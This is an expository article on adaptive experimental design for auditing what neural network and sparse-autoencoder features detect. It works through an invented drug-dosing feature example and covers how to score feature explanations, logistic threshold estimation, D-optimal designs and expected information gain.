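# Adaptive experimental design for characterizing neural network features

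## Features, probing inputs and why the choice of input matters

In adaptive experimental design, the results so far determine what to measure next. This is useful when each measurement takes substantial resources and some measurements are far more informative than others. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face both conditions. A language model accepts almost any text, but a researcher who wants to know what one of its internal parts responds to can closely examine only a small fraction of those texts.

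Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers as it processes an input. A *feature* is one position in that list (a neuron), or a direction that combines many positions, which researchers treat as a detector of something in the input. Its *activation* is the number it takes on a given input, and it *fires* when that number passes a cutoff, often zero. Language models produce a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so getting one value for a whole text requires a pooling rule, which combines the activations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents find features for a given concept, averages the three largest activations.

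Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is why much current work takes its features from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sparse combination of many learned features. Call the layer's list of numbers h. The SAE turns h into m activations z₁ to z_m, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of h:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

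Here b is a fixed offset and each d is the direction for one feature. In the SAEs that Tan and colleagues use, m is 131,072. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that SAE designs differ in how they set activations to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, below which its activation is zero. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest scores on each input, so a feature with a positive score is still off if at least k others score higher. Researchers can also intervene on a feature by adding a multiple of its d to h while the model runs ("steering"), which shows how the feature affects the model's output.

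SAE training doesn't label features, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to and write an *explanation*, which *SAGE* (2025) defines as a description of the input patterns that cause the feature to activate. With a *linear probe*, researchers choose a property first, such as harmful intent, then collect labelled examples and train a linear classifier on activations to detect it. They are still guessing that the probe detects that property in inputs beyond the training examples.

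An audit tests whether a feature's name is accurate. People act on these names, for instance when they let a feature trigger a warning or study a "harmful request" feature to learn how a model handles harmful requests in general. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that if such a feature fires on only some harmful requests, researchers learn something much narrower from studying it.

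### What the strongest activations leave out

The usual evidence for an explanation is a list of the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that shows such a list by default. The list is a sensible place to begin because it is easy to produce and its entries often share an obvious theme, but that theme can come from the dataset as much as from the feature.

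*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) shows that the sentences that most activate a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, can follow different patterns in different datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia opened with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also found a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in a top-ten list is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything specific.

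SAE features tend to have more coherent top inputs than that, but those inputs still reveal little about weak activations. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature is named for its top inputs, yet *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* observes that the feature usually fires on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. An auditor still can't dismiss weak activations as noise. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scored features by whether a judge could spot an intruder among texts that activate the feature. Texts with the lowest activations were the hardest to interpret, but for the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even on those texts, compared with 20% for guessing.

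A list of inputs that fire a feature, however long, can't show which inputs should fire it but don't. To find such inputs, Tian and colleagues tested features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each feature, they had a language model write ten new texts resembling the ones that fire it, then counted how many of the ten did so. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that had scored highly for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written texts don't seem to explain these failures, because human annotators judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from real firing examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. The true share of features that miss inputs they should fire on may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had already dropped nearly four-fifths of the features in their sample, either for firing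 too rarely or for not firing on shortened versions of their own examples.

One known cause is absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra, training it to keep few features active can leave the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines a similar loss, in which features that fire on a noun stop firing when an adjective is added to the prompt. In other cases, the feature works but its explanation is wrong. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described one as web development instructions, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit that description did not activate it.

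A well-chosen input can quickly show what a feature detects. In the benchmark of Tan and colleagues, one agent had a candidate feature for "cat" that fired at 32.92 on sentences about cats. The agent then wrote texts that contained the letters "cat" but were not about cats. The candidate fired at 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and at 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the string of letters, and the agent dropped it.

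### Why repeating a query teaches nothing

Each such measurement is a *query*, an observation that uses part of the experiment's budget. A query can be running an input through the model, buying a label for an input or intervening on the feature. Unlike in most sciences, repeating a doubtful observation is nearly always a waste when measuring activations, because a network given the same text under the same conditions returns the same number.

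The same input can produce slightly different activations when the running conditions change. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the forward pass, the computation from input to activations and output scores, repeats exactly when the server handles the same set of requests. But a shared server processes several users' texts in one batch, and the size of the batch varies with the load. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found such differences across GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes, and they almost vanished at 32-bit precision. That work measured whole models' outputs. For a feature, rounding should matter mainly when the activation is right at the cutoff for firing, and an auditor who controls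 the hardware can fix the batch size and precision.

Biological neurons and human observers can respond differently to the same input. A person who hears the same faint tone twice may notice it only once, and repeating the tone gives a better estimate of how often they notice it. A feature either fires on a given text or does not, so repeating the text adds no information. If an auditor finds that a feature "fires on 70% of dosing questions with two typing errors", the 70% is the share of those messages on which it fires. Estimating that share more precisely requires new messages.

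The choice of texts to represent a condition can make a large difference. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored explanations by how well a language model could predict activations from them, and varied one part of the procedure at a time. For SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in that score, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Each draw also used new language model calls, so some of that variation probably comes from the scoring rather than the texts.

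Labels vary as well, but repeating them helps. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured a 13% error rate among crowd workers who labelled images for simple concepts such as "lizard". Language models used as judges are also inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so verdicts should vary less on clear-cut items. About eleven votes were enough for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. However, more votes don't correct bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes this problem, which arises when, for example, a judge always prefers whichever answer comes first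 and so gives perfectly consistent verdicts.

When the query is an intervention and the auditor reads its effect from the text the model then generates, sampling adds variation, because language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, distinguish this randomness from the numerical effects of the server, because the draw repeats exactly when the random seed and everything else are fixed. To find the typical effect of an intervention, an auditor should run it several times with different seeds.

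### An invented case: the drug-dosing feature

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and one SAE feature in its model has the explanation "questions about drug dosing". The company wants to send a question through stricter checks whenever the feature fires. The company, the feature and the figures in this example are invented, but the idea is plausible, since the 20 tasks of Tan and colleagues include finding a feature for medication dosing instructions in a real model. Such an explanation can be wrong. In their clinical-symptom task, one agent submitted a feature that fired at 70.25 on a patient history with no symptoms in it, apparently because it responded to the format of clinical documents.

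The auditor's *pool*, or fixed collection of inputs, is 100,000 stored user messages. Running them all through the model takes little compute, and the feature fires on 1,000 of them (1%). Deciding whether a message really asks about dosing requires a person, which is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that labelling every input in a vision dataset for a single explanation would cost about $600. The auditor can afford 200 labels, which is the *query budget*.

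The feature may miss dosing questions that contain typing errors, such as "how mcuh ibuprofin for 4 yr old". The stored messages contain some of these errors, and a planned phone app will bring more. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the pool and the *target distribution*, which is the set of inputs the audit's conclusion is meant to cover. The shift is modest because the text of the message changes but the request does not. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tests linear probes on such messages and also uses only edits that preserve the user's intent. Paraphrases are a modest shift too ("how many of these can I take" for "what is the maximum dose"), as are new document types, such as forwarded pharmacy emails that contain dosing questions.

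An auditor who uses all 200 labels on the strongest activations will learn whether the top fifth of the firing messages concern dosing, but nothing about the 99,000 messages on which the feature stays off. If 500 of those were misspelled dosing questions, the feature would miss at least a third of all the dosing questions in the pool, a serious failure for a safety check.

A *fixed random sample* of 200 messages, all picked before any label comes back, would probably not reveal this. On average it would contain one of the 500, and about 37% of the time it would contain none (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Labelling errors would make it even harder to detect. The sample would hold about three dosing questions and 197 other messages. At their error rate of 13%, crowd workers would wrongly mark about 26 of those 197 as dosing. Even at 2%, there would be about four wrong "dosing" labels, more than the number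 of correct ones.

### Choosing the next input from the answers so far

An *adaptive design* spends the budget in a loop of four steps.

1. **Predict.** A *surrogate model*, a cheap stand-in for the labeller, estimates how likely each unlabelled message is to concern dosing. A small text classifier that tolerates misspellings would do.
2. **Choose.** An *acquisition rule*, a formula that scores the candidates, picks the next message. Here it might favour messages that look like dosing questions to the surrogate but leave the feature off.
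3. **Observe.** The auditor buys the label.
4. **Update.** The surrogate takes in the new label, its predictions change, and the loop starts again until the budget runs out.

If we find four missed dosing questions in the first thirty messages we label, all with misspelled drug names, we can label other messages with misspelled drug names next. We can't do this with a sample fixed in advance.

Apart from labelling errors, the share of misses in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the pool, and it doesn't depend on the quality of a surrogate. An adaptive sample deliberately over-represents some inputs, so its raw shares mean little until the auditor corrects them. A bad surrogate can also do harm. If it rates misspelled messages as unlikely to concern dosing, it will direct labelling away from the failures that the auditor is worried about.

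Three fields have studied how to choose inputs well. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, picks the inputs whose observed responses give the most precise estimates of an assumed model's parameters. Psychophysics, the measurement of human perception, finds thresholds, such as the faintest tone a person can hear, by choosing each stimulus based on the person's earlier answers. Active learning, a branch of machine learning, picks the unlabelled examples whose labels would most improve a classifier.

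Work on network features has mostly used the loop of adaptive experimental design without its formulas. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), a language model proposes an explanation, writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve matched texts that should not, checks the activations and revises the explanation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the proposer, a revised explanation ranked above the original for 79% of 300 features. This is weak evidence that revision helps, because up to four revisions competed against one original, and if all five were equally good, a revision would still rank first about 80% of the time. The individual cases are more persuasive. For one feature, an explanation written from its top inputs described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting.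 After a few rounds of testing, every leading explanation specified that the text was in informal French, which the original had left out.

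## Deciding what to measure and which inputs to allow

Suppose the dosing feature has just fired weakly on "how mcuh ibuprofin for 4 yr old". The best message to try next depends on what the auditor wants to know. To find the feature's strongest input, the auditor should vary a message that made the feature fire more strongly. To find out how many typing errors it takes to stop the feature from firing, the auditor should add another error to this message, because the feature seems close to switching off. To find out how many dosing questions the feature misses, the auditor should get labels for messages on which it stayed off.

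The table below defines the quantities that an audit might measure. In it, a(x) is the feature's activation on input x, and c(x) is 1 if x contains the concept in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. The letter s stands for a measured property of the input, such as its number of typing errors, and p(s) is the *response curve*, the share of inputs with a given value of s on which the feature fires.

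| Quantity | Definition | A useful next query |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest input | The allowed x with the largest a(x) | A variation on the strongest input so far |
| Threshold and slope | The s at which p(s) = 0.5, and the steepness of p there | New inputs with s near the estimated threshold |
| Boundary of the firing region | The inputs at which a(x) just reaches the cutoff for firing | An input halfway between a firing text and a similar silent one |
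| Precision | Firing inputs with the concept ÷ all firing inputs | A label for a firing input |
| Recall | Firing inputs with the concept ÷ all inputs with the concept | A label for a silent input that may contain the concept |
| Correlation | Mean of (a(x) − mean a)(c(x) − mean c), divided by the standard deviations of a and c | A label for an input with an unusually high activation |
| Effect on outputs | Change in the model's output when the auditor amplifies the feature | The same prompt at another strength |

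### Scoring an explanation

Researchers differ on which quantity they call "precision" and which they call "recall". The definitions in the table treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which suits an audit of a safety check. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires, which swaps the two names. The results below use the table's definitions.

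Their example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has a precision of 100%, because every picture the neuron fires on shows an animal, but a recall of only 50%. "Dog" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%. Only "pet" scores 100% on both. An auditor who labels only the inputs that make the neuron fire measures only precision, and can't tell "pet" from "animal".

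Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests on this idea and applied them to 18 scoring formulas, using neurons and linear probes from vision and language models. One test removes half of the correct concept labels at random, and the other adds about as many wrong labels as there are correct ones. A sound score should fall in both tests. Precision didn't fall for any neuron when wrong labels were added. Accuracy failed both tests, because when a concept is rare, nearly every input counts as a correct "no". If all 1,000 messages that activate the dosing feature concern dosing, but the feature misses another 500 dosing messages, its accuracy is 99.5% and its recall is 67%.

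Five formulas passed, including correlation and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Correlation was also the best at picking out the right explanation for neurons whose function was already known, though most of these were in the networks' final layers, and hidden neurons may behave differently. It uses the strength of each activation, so the auditor doesn't have to pick a cutoff. But it too failed when half the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations and half from a random draw. Earlier studies had used this kind of mixture to reduce the number of labels needed, but an auditor who does the same has to correct for the oversampling.

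### Three aims from sensory neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same choice of what to measure in biological neurons. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) reviews experiments that use a neuron's responses so far to choose the next stimulus. Three aims recur in these experiments: finding the best stimulus, finding sets of stimuli that give equal responses, and estimating a full model of the response. Let f(x) be the neuron's expected firing rate for stimulus x.

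The best stimulus is the x with the highest f(x) among those allowed. Finding it doesn't show how the response changes around it. It may be an isolated peak, one point on a long ridge of equally good stimuli, or a peak in one direction and a valley in another. An experimenter also can't prove that no better stimulus exists. The result depends on which stimuli the experimenter allows. Many sensory neurons fire more as contrast rises, so a search without a limit on contrast mostly finds the highest contrast the equipment can produce. A text feature could behave similarly if repeating a drug name kept raising its activation.

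An equal-response set contains the stimuli for which f(x) equals some chosen level. If that level is the cutoff for firing, the set is the boundary of the firing region. The set's shape shows how a neuron combines its inputs. For locust hearing receptors, the combinations of pure tones that gave equal responses formed ellipses, as they would if the receptor added up the tones' energy. But each set describes only one response level, and the method has mostly worked with two or three stimulus dimensions, far fewer than the number of ways texts can differ.

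An experimenter can assume a form for f and choose each stimulus to estimate its parameters. The full model then lets the experimenter calculate the best stimulus and the equal-response sets without further experiments. But the assumed form may be wrong, and sometimes the data can't even determine the parameters. Suppose the model is f(x) = v·g(wx), where w is the weight into a hidden unit and v is the weight out of it. If the stimuli cover only a narrow range, g may look like a simple power, g(u) = uᵅ. Then f(x) = v·wᵅ·xᵅ, and the data determine the product v·wᵅ but neither weight. In simulations, DiMattina and Zhang recovered the true weights by using stimuli that covered more of g's range. An auditor who tests only dosing questions with no errors or one error has a similar problem, because curves with very different thresholds would fit the results.

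Unlike a biological neuron, a network feature already has an exact formula for a(x), given by the network's weights. But nobody can explain the feature just by reading millions of weights, so the auditor still has to experiment.

### Mapping the "tuning landscape" of artificial neurons

Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, applied an early version of this program to artificial neurons. They used only the neurons' responses, ignoring the weights, so that the method could also work on biological neurons. They tested 100 one-level and 100 two-level image networks with random, untrained weights. The inputs were small image patches, all with the same total energy to rule out the contrast problem.

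For each neuron, they first used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, to search for the best patch. It draws a batch of patches from a bell-shaped distribution, measures the responses, moves and reshapes the distribution towards the patches that did best, and repeats. From the best patch they moved outwards in five steps. At each distance they looked for the patch that kept the response highest (the invariance path) and the patch that reduced it most (the selectivity path). They allowed 100 measurements per pixel to find the best patch and 20 per pixel for each step of each path. For the 441-pixel patches of the two-level networks, this comes to about 132,000 measurements per neuron, before any repeats.

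Neurons at both depths had invariance paths on which the response stayed high. On the selectivity paths, the response of the one-level neurons fell no faster than that of a neuron that just computes a weighted sum of pixels, while the response of the two-level neurons fell much faster. The best patches alone would not have shown this. A few patches on the invariance paths also got a stronger response than the supposed best patch. Tsai and Cox compared the best patches with 10,000 patches from photographs of faces and found no close match.

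Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, updated the approach by using an image generator trained on natural-looking pictures to produce the candidates. The search tries to get as far as possible from a reference image while keeping the unit's response the same. The changes that the units seemed to tolerate depended on how the search measured distance. When it measured distance in pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. When it used a middle layer of the network, they changed in texture, and when it used a late layer, they changed in pose. An auditor who wants to know how far an input can change before a feature stops firing therefore has to choose a measure of distance first. For text, counting changed characters would lead to quite different boundaries from comparing meanings.

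### Measuring sensitivity without an explanation

When a feature fails to fire on a text that fits its explanation, either the feature or the explanation could be at fault. Tian and colleagues removed this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation. They had GPT-4.1-mini generate ten texts per feature from only 15 examples that fire it, and defined the feature's *sensitivity* as the share of generated texts that fired it. The examples came from two million tokens of text and included the ten strongest, plus five sampled with a preference for higher activations. They cut each example to the token that fired and the ten tokens on either side. Adding an automated explanation to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to fire the feature, apparently because such explanations were often too general.

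Sensitivity was only weakly related to a standard interpretability score (correlation 0.24), so that score can't replace measuring sensitivity. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in all seven SAE designs tested.

These averages are more reliable than any single feature's score. A feature that truly fires on 80% of such texts would still fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. In about 30% of the generated texts, the part meant to fire the feature came within the first six tokens, with little context before it, and these texts failed to fire the feature more often. Eight features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, and this early placement may be the reason for three of them.

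An earlier study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found much worse results. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 text snippets. They found that well-known SAE features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not fire on the most relevant snippets. The two studies are compatible because they use different criteria for which inputs should fire the feature. Tian and colleagues used texts that resemble the feature's own examples, while Turner and colleagues used any text about the broad topic. The company in the dosing example needs the broader measure because it wants to catch every kind of dosing question.

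### Where the inputs come from

A natural pool, such as the company's stored messages, is the most realistic source, at least for the users and period it came from. It covers each kind of input in proportion to how common it is, so when it fails, it usually has too few of the rare ones. Even with 160,000 snippets, Turner and colleagues had too little text about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The advantage of their method is that the language model only has to recognise the concept, not think of all the ways people write about it.

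The auditor can also build a family of inputs that vary along one measured dimension, such as dosing questions with one, two, three or more typing errors added. This covers the chosen dimension thoroughly, including values that are rare in the pool, and is the natural way to measure a threshold. Realism depends on the edits, since randomly swapped letters may not look like the mistakes people make on a phone. The method typically fails because the feature depends on something outside the family. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) found an example in a computer model of neurons in V4, a visual area of the brain. Images of 3D shapes optimised for each neuron got weaker responses than images whose pixels were optimised freely, even though the researchers had picked neurons that seemed to prefer shapes.

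A generator, usually a language model, can write texts of any kind on request, including rare ones. Human ratings of Tian and colleagues' texts suggest that generated texts can be realistic, but they cover only the variations that the generator produces. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tested descriptions of monkey visual neurons by generating images from the descriptions and running the images through a model of the neurons. For one neuron that responds to eye-like shapes, the images had the right shapes but didn't fully reflect that background colour doesn't affect its response. A test on such images would make the neuron look more selective than it is.

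Generated texts also make it easy to skip labelling. Researchers who skip it count each text written for the concept as a positive and every text in an ordinary dataset as a negative, although some of the ordinary texts contain the concept too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these missing labels favour explanations that are too narrow, and suggest having a model label all the inputs, generated or not.

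### What each kind of query costs

A forward pass takes the least compute of any query and gives the activations of every feature in the SAE. Once the auditor has stored the activations for the whole pool, they only need to sort them to find the pool's strongest input for any feature.

Labels come free only in artificial data such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which scores the precision and recall of SAE features on activations built from 16,384 known components. In a real audit, once activations for the whole pool are cheap, labels are the scarce resource, and the quantity wanted determines where to spend them. Let q be the share of the 1,000 firing messages that concern dosing, and m the same share among the 99,000 silent ones. Precision is simply q, so the auditor should label firing messages. Recall depends on both:

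recall = 1,000q ÷ (1,000q + 99,000m)

With q at 100%, raising m from zero to 0.5% cuts recall from 100% to 67%. If q then drops to 90%, recall falls only to 65%. An auditor estimating recall should therefore label mostly silent messages. Estimating correlation requires labels from both groups, but Oikarinen and colleagues showed in their crowd-sourcing study that a weighted sample can keep the number of labels small.

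Interventions are different again, because the auditor has to run the model anew for each feature, strength and prompt. The cheapest version compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the intervention. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) adds up the absolute differences over all possible tokens t and averages the sum over prompts x:

δ = average over x of Σₜ |p_steered(t given x) − p_base(t given x)|

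This measure is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. Computing it takes two forward passes per prompt and no generated text, but it doesn't show whether the change is related to the concept. The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. In a model with nine billion parameters, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 showed no sufficient response at any strength tested. A null result therefore only rules out a sufficient response up to the highest strength tested.

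The auditor needs generated text to find out whether amplifying the dosing feature makes the model talk about doses. Tan and colleagues generate three answers to each prompt: one without intervention, one with the feature amplified and one with a random direction of the same length added. A language model rates each answer twice for relevance to the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. The feature gets credit only for the amount by which its answer outscores the better control. Each prompt takes three generations and six ratings, in addition to the runs needed to find a strength at which the output stays coherent.

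The extra work is hard to avoid, because how well a feature detects a concept poorly predicts its effect on the output. In the benchmark of Tan and colleagues, the best AI agent scored 92.91 for finding features that fire selectively on a concept, close to the 98.92 of features picked by experts. For steering, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise found that features whose activations match a concept well are often ineffective for steering towards it. If the company only wants the feature to trigger a warning, it can skip interventions.

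For the dosing feature, the choices look like this:

| Audit question | Quantity | Inputs | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it fire hardest? | Strongest input | Stored messages, then generated texts | Sort by activation, then revise the best texts |
| How many typing errors does it tolerate? | Threshold and slope | Dosing questions with a set number of errors | Adaptive threshold measurement |
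| Which small edits switch it off? | Boundary of the firing region | Edited copies of firing messages | Search between firing and silent versions |
| Are the messages it flags about dosing? | Precision | Stored messages that fire it | Random sample of labels |
| How many dosing questions does it miss? | Recall | Silent stored messages, plus generated texts for rare kinds | Adaptive choice of labels, with a correction for oversampling |
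| Does its strength track the concept? | Correlation | All stored messages | Weighted sample of labels |
| Does it change the chatbot's answers? | Effect on outputs | A fixed set of prompts | Interventions at several strengths, with random directions as controls |

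## Choosing inputs when the form of the response is known

Suppose the auditor of the dosing feature wants to know how many typing errors it tolerates. They can add s errors to a dosing question and record whether the feature fires. If they also assume a formula for the response curve p(s), they can calculate in advance how much each value of s would help, which is what optimal design does. A common assumption for yes/no responses is the logistic curve:

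p(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β(s − τ)))

Here τ is the threshold and β is the slope parameter, which sets how quickly firing drops off around τ. With τ = 4 and β = 1, the feature fires on 98% of questions with no errors, 88% of those with two, 50% of those with four and 12% of those with six. Each query must use a new question, since repeating one adds no information.

### The information in one yes/no answer

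Let y be 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood of one answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to τ measures how strongly the answer pulls on the estimate of the threshold:

(y − p) ÷ (p(1 − p)) × dp/dτ = β(y − p)

The right-hand side follows because dp/dτ = βp(1 − p) for a logistic curve. The average of β(y − p) is zero, and its variance is the *Fisher information* about τ from one query at s:

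I(s) = β²p(1 − p)

The information from a query, I(s), is largest at p = 0.5, so if the auditor knows the slope, the best place to query is the threshold. After n queries at s, the standard error of the estimated threshold is roughly 1 ÷ √(n × I(s)). With β = 1, a query at the threshold gives information of 0.25, so 100 queries give a standard error of 1 ÷ √25 = 0.2 errors. Three units away, at one error or seven, p is 0.95 or 0.05 and the information is 0.045. The standard error after 100 queries is then 0.47, and reducing it to 0.2 takes about 553 queries.

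The threshold is the most informative place to query, even though answers are noisiest there. The general formula for the information is (dp/dτ)² ÷ (p(1 − p)), where the numerator is the squared steepness of the curve and the denominator is the noise. Moving three units away from the threshold cuts the noise by a factor of 5.5 but the squared steepness by a factor of 31, so the information falls.

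### When the slope is unknown too

The same derivative with respect to β is (y − p)(τ − s), which is zero at s = τ, so queries at the threshold provide no information about the slope. The best queries for estimating the slope alone lie about 2.4 ÷ β from the threshold on either side, where the feature fires on 8% or 92% of questions.

To handle both parameters together, write a design ξ as a list of input levels sᵢ with the share wᵢ of the queries that each one gets. The information per query is then a 2 × 2 matrix:

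M(ξ) = Σᵢ wᵢ f(sᵢ)f(sᵢ)ᵀ, where f(s) = √(p(1 − p)) × (β, τ − s)

The inverse of nM(ξ) approximates the variances and covariance of the two estimates after n queries. Two such matrices can't always be ranked by size, so statisticians reduce each to a single number, chosen according to the aim.

| Criterion | The best design has | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | the largest determinant of M | Estimate all the parameters well together |
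| c-optimality | the smallest cᵀM⁻¹c, for a chosen vector c | Estimate one combination of the parameters |
| G-optimality | the smallest maximum, over s, of d(s, ξ) = f(s)ᵀM⁻¹f(s) | Avoid a bad prediction at any allowed input |

The D-optimal design for the logistic curve places half of the queries at τ − x/β and half at τ + x/β, with x ≈ 1.54. This value of x maximizes the determinant of M, which is (x × p(1 − p))². The auditor should therefore split the queries equally between the two levels at which the feature fires on about 82% and 18% of questions. With β = 1, 100 queries give standard errors of 0.26 for the threshold and 0.17 for the slope. The threshold estimate is a little less precise than with all 100 queries at the threshold, but the auditor also gets an estimate of the slope.

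According to Panda and Biswal, Abdelbasit and Plackett (1983) showed that the best logistic design with an even number of points needs only two distinct ones, so adding more input levels doesn't help. *Support Points of Locally Optimal Designs for Nonlinear Models with Two Parameters* (Yang and Stufken, 2009) gives an algebraic method for finding the best input levels for other two-parameter curves, such as the probit.

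In the dosing example, the two levels are 2.46 and 5.54 errors, but a message can only have a whole number of errors. Using two and six errors instead takes only about 7% more queries to reach the same determinant. Even a crude design can do well if it covers the right range. Spreading the queries evenly over zero to eight errors takes about 1.3 times as many as the optimal design. Spreading them over zero to 20 errors takes about 2.75 times as many, because most of the messages then have so many errors that the feature almost never fires. Optimal design saves the most queries when the auditor would otherwise have to search a wide range.

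c-optimality suits an auditor who cares about one number. Suppose the company wants to know how many errors a question can have before the feature's firing rate falls to 90%. On paper, the c-optimal design puts every query at exactly that level. With β = 1, 100 queries then give a standard error of 0.33 for the answer, compared with 0.46 for the D-optimal design. But if the guessed level is wrong, the design provides no estimate of the slope with which to correct it.

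The quantity d(s, ξ) in G-optimality compares two variances at s. It is n times the variance of the fitted firing probability, divided by the variance of a single answer. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the designs with the smallest maximum of d are the same ones that maximise the determinant. If k is the number of parameters, their *equivalence theorem* is:

ξ is D-optimal ⇔ ξ is G-optimal ⇔ max over s of d(s, ξ) = k

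The maximum of d is at least k for every design, and an optimal design has d equal to k at its own input levels. The theorem assumes that the shares wᵢ can take any value, so a design with a whole number of queries may only come close to the optimum. An auditor can quickly test a proposed design by checking whether d exceeds k anywhere. For the two-point design above, d peaks at exactly 2 at its two levels and is 1.7 at the threshold. If the auditor instead splits the queries evenly between three units below the threshold and three units above, d reaches 5.5 at the threshold. This exceeds k, which is 2 here, so the design is not optimal, and the position of the peak shows where to add queries.

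### The best inputs depend on the answer

The auditor must already know τ and β to put queries at τ ± 1.54/β. Panda and Biswal trace the usual response to Chernoff, who in 1953 proposed designing for a best guess of the parameters. Statisticians call such designs *locally optimal*. A bad guess can increase the number of queries needed, especially when the curve is steep. If the auditor puts every query at four errors and the true threshold is seven, they need 5.5 times as many queries as they would at seven when β = 1, and about 100 times as many when β = 2.

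Linear models with Gaussian noise don't have this problem. Loredo explains in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* that the observed values change the estimate but not how uncertain it is, so an experimenter can choose the best design in advance. Adapting to the answers helps only when the value of a query depends on something the experimenter is still trying to learn.

One remedy is to update the design sequentially. The auditor runs a small batch of queries over a wide range, fits the curve, runs another batch at the best inputs for that curve, and repeats. But early fits can be badly wrong. If the feature happens to fire on every question with up to three errors and on none with five or more, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and the two recommended input levels become the same. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, object more generally that a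 design based on a point estimate ignores the uncertainty the experiment is supposed to reduce.

The other remedy is to use a prior, a probability distribution over the values that τ and β might have. The auditor can then pick the design that performs best on average over the prior, for instance the one with the largest average log det M. When the prior is wide, this design spreads the queries out. An auditor who doesn't trust any prior can choose the design that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible values, although this may reduce precision at the likely values to protect against unlikely ones.

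The two remedies work well together. The auditor starts with a prior, chooses a query, updates the prior with the answer and chooses again. This requires a score for single queries that accounts for the current uncertainty.

### Expected information gain

Lindley proposed such a score in 1956. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters, here τ and β, and measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, H. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and largest when all values are equally likely. The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a query at s is the average drop in entropy from before the answer to after it:

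EIG(s) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ given y, s)]

Here E_y is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely they are under the current beliefs. Writing out the entropies turns this into the average of log p(θ given y, s) − log p(θ) over θ and y. By Bayes' rule, p(θ given y, s) ÷ p(θ) equals p(y given θ, s) ÷ p(y given s). Substituting the second ratio for the first gives a form that involves only predictions of the answer:

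EIG(s) = H[p(y given s)] − E_θ H[p(y given θ, s)]

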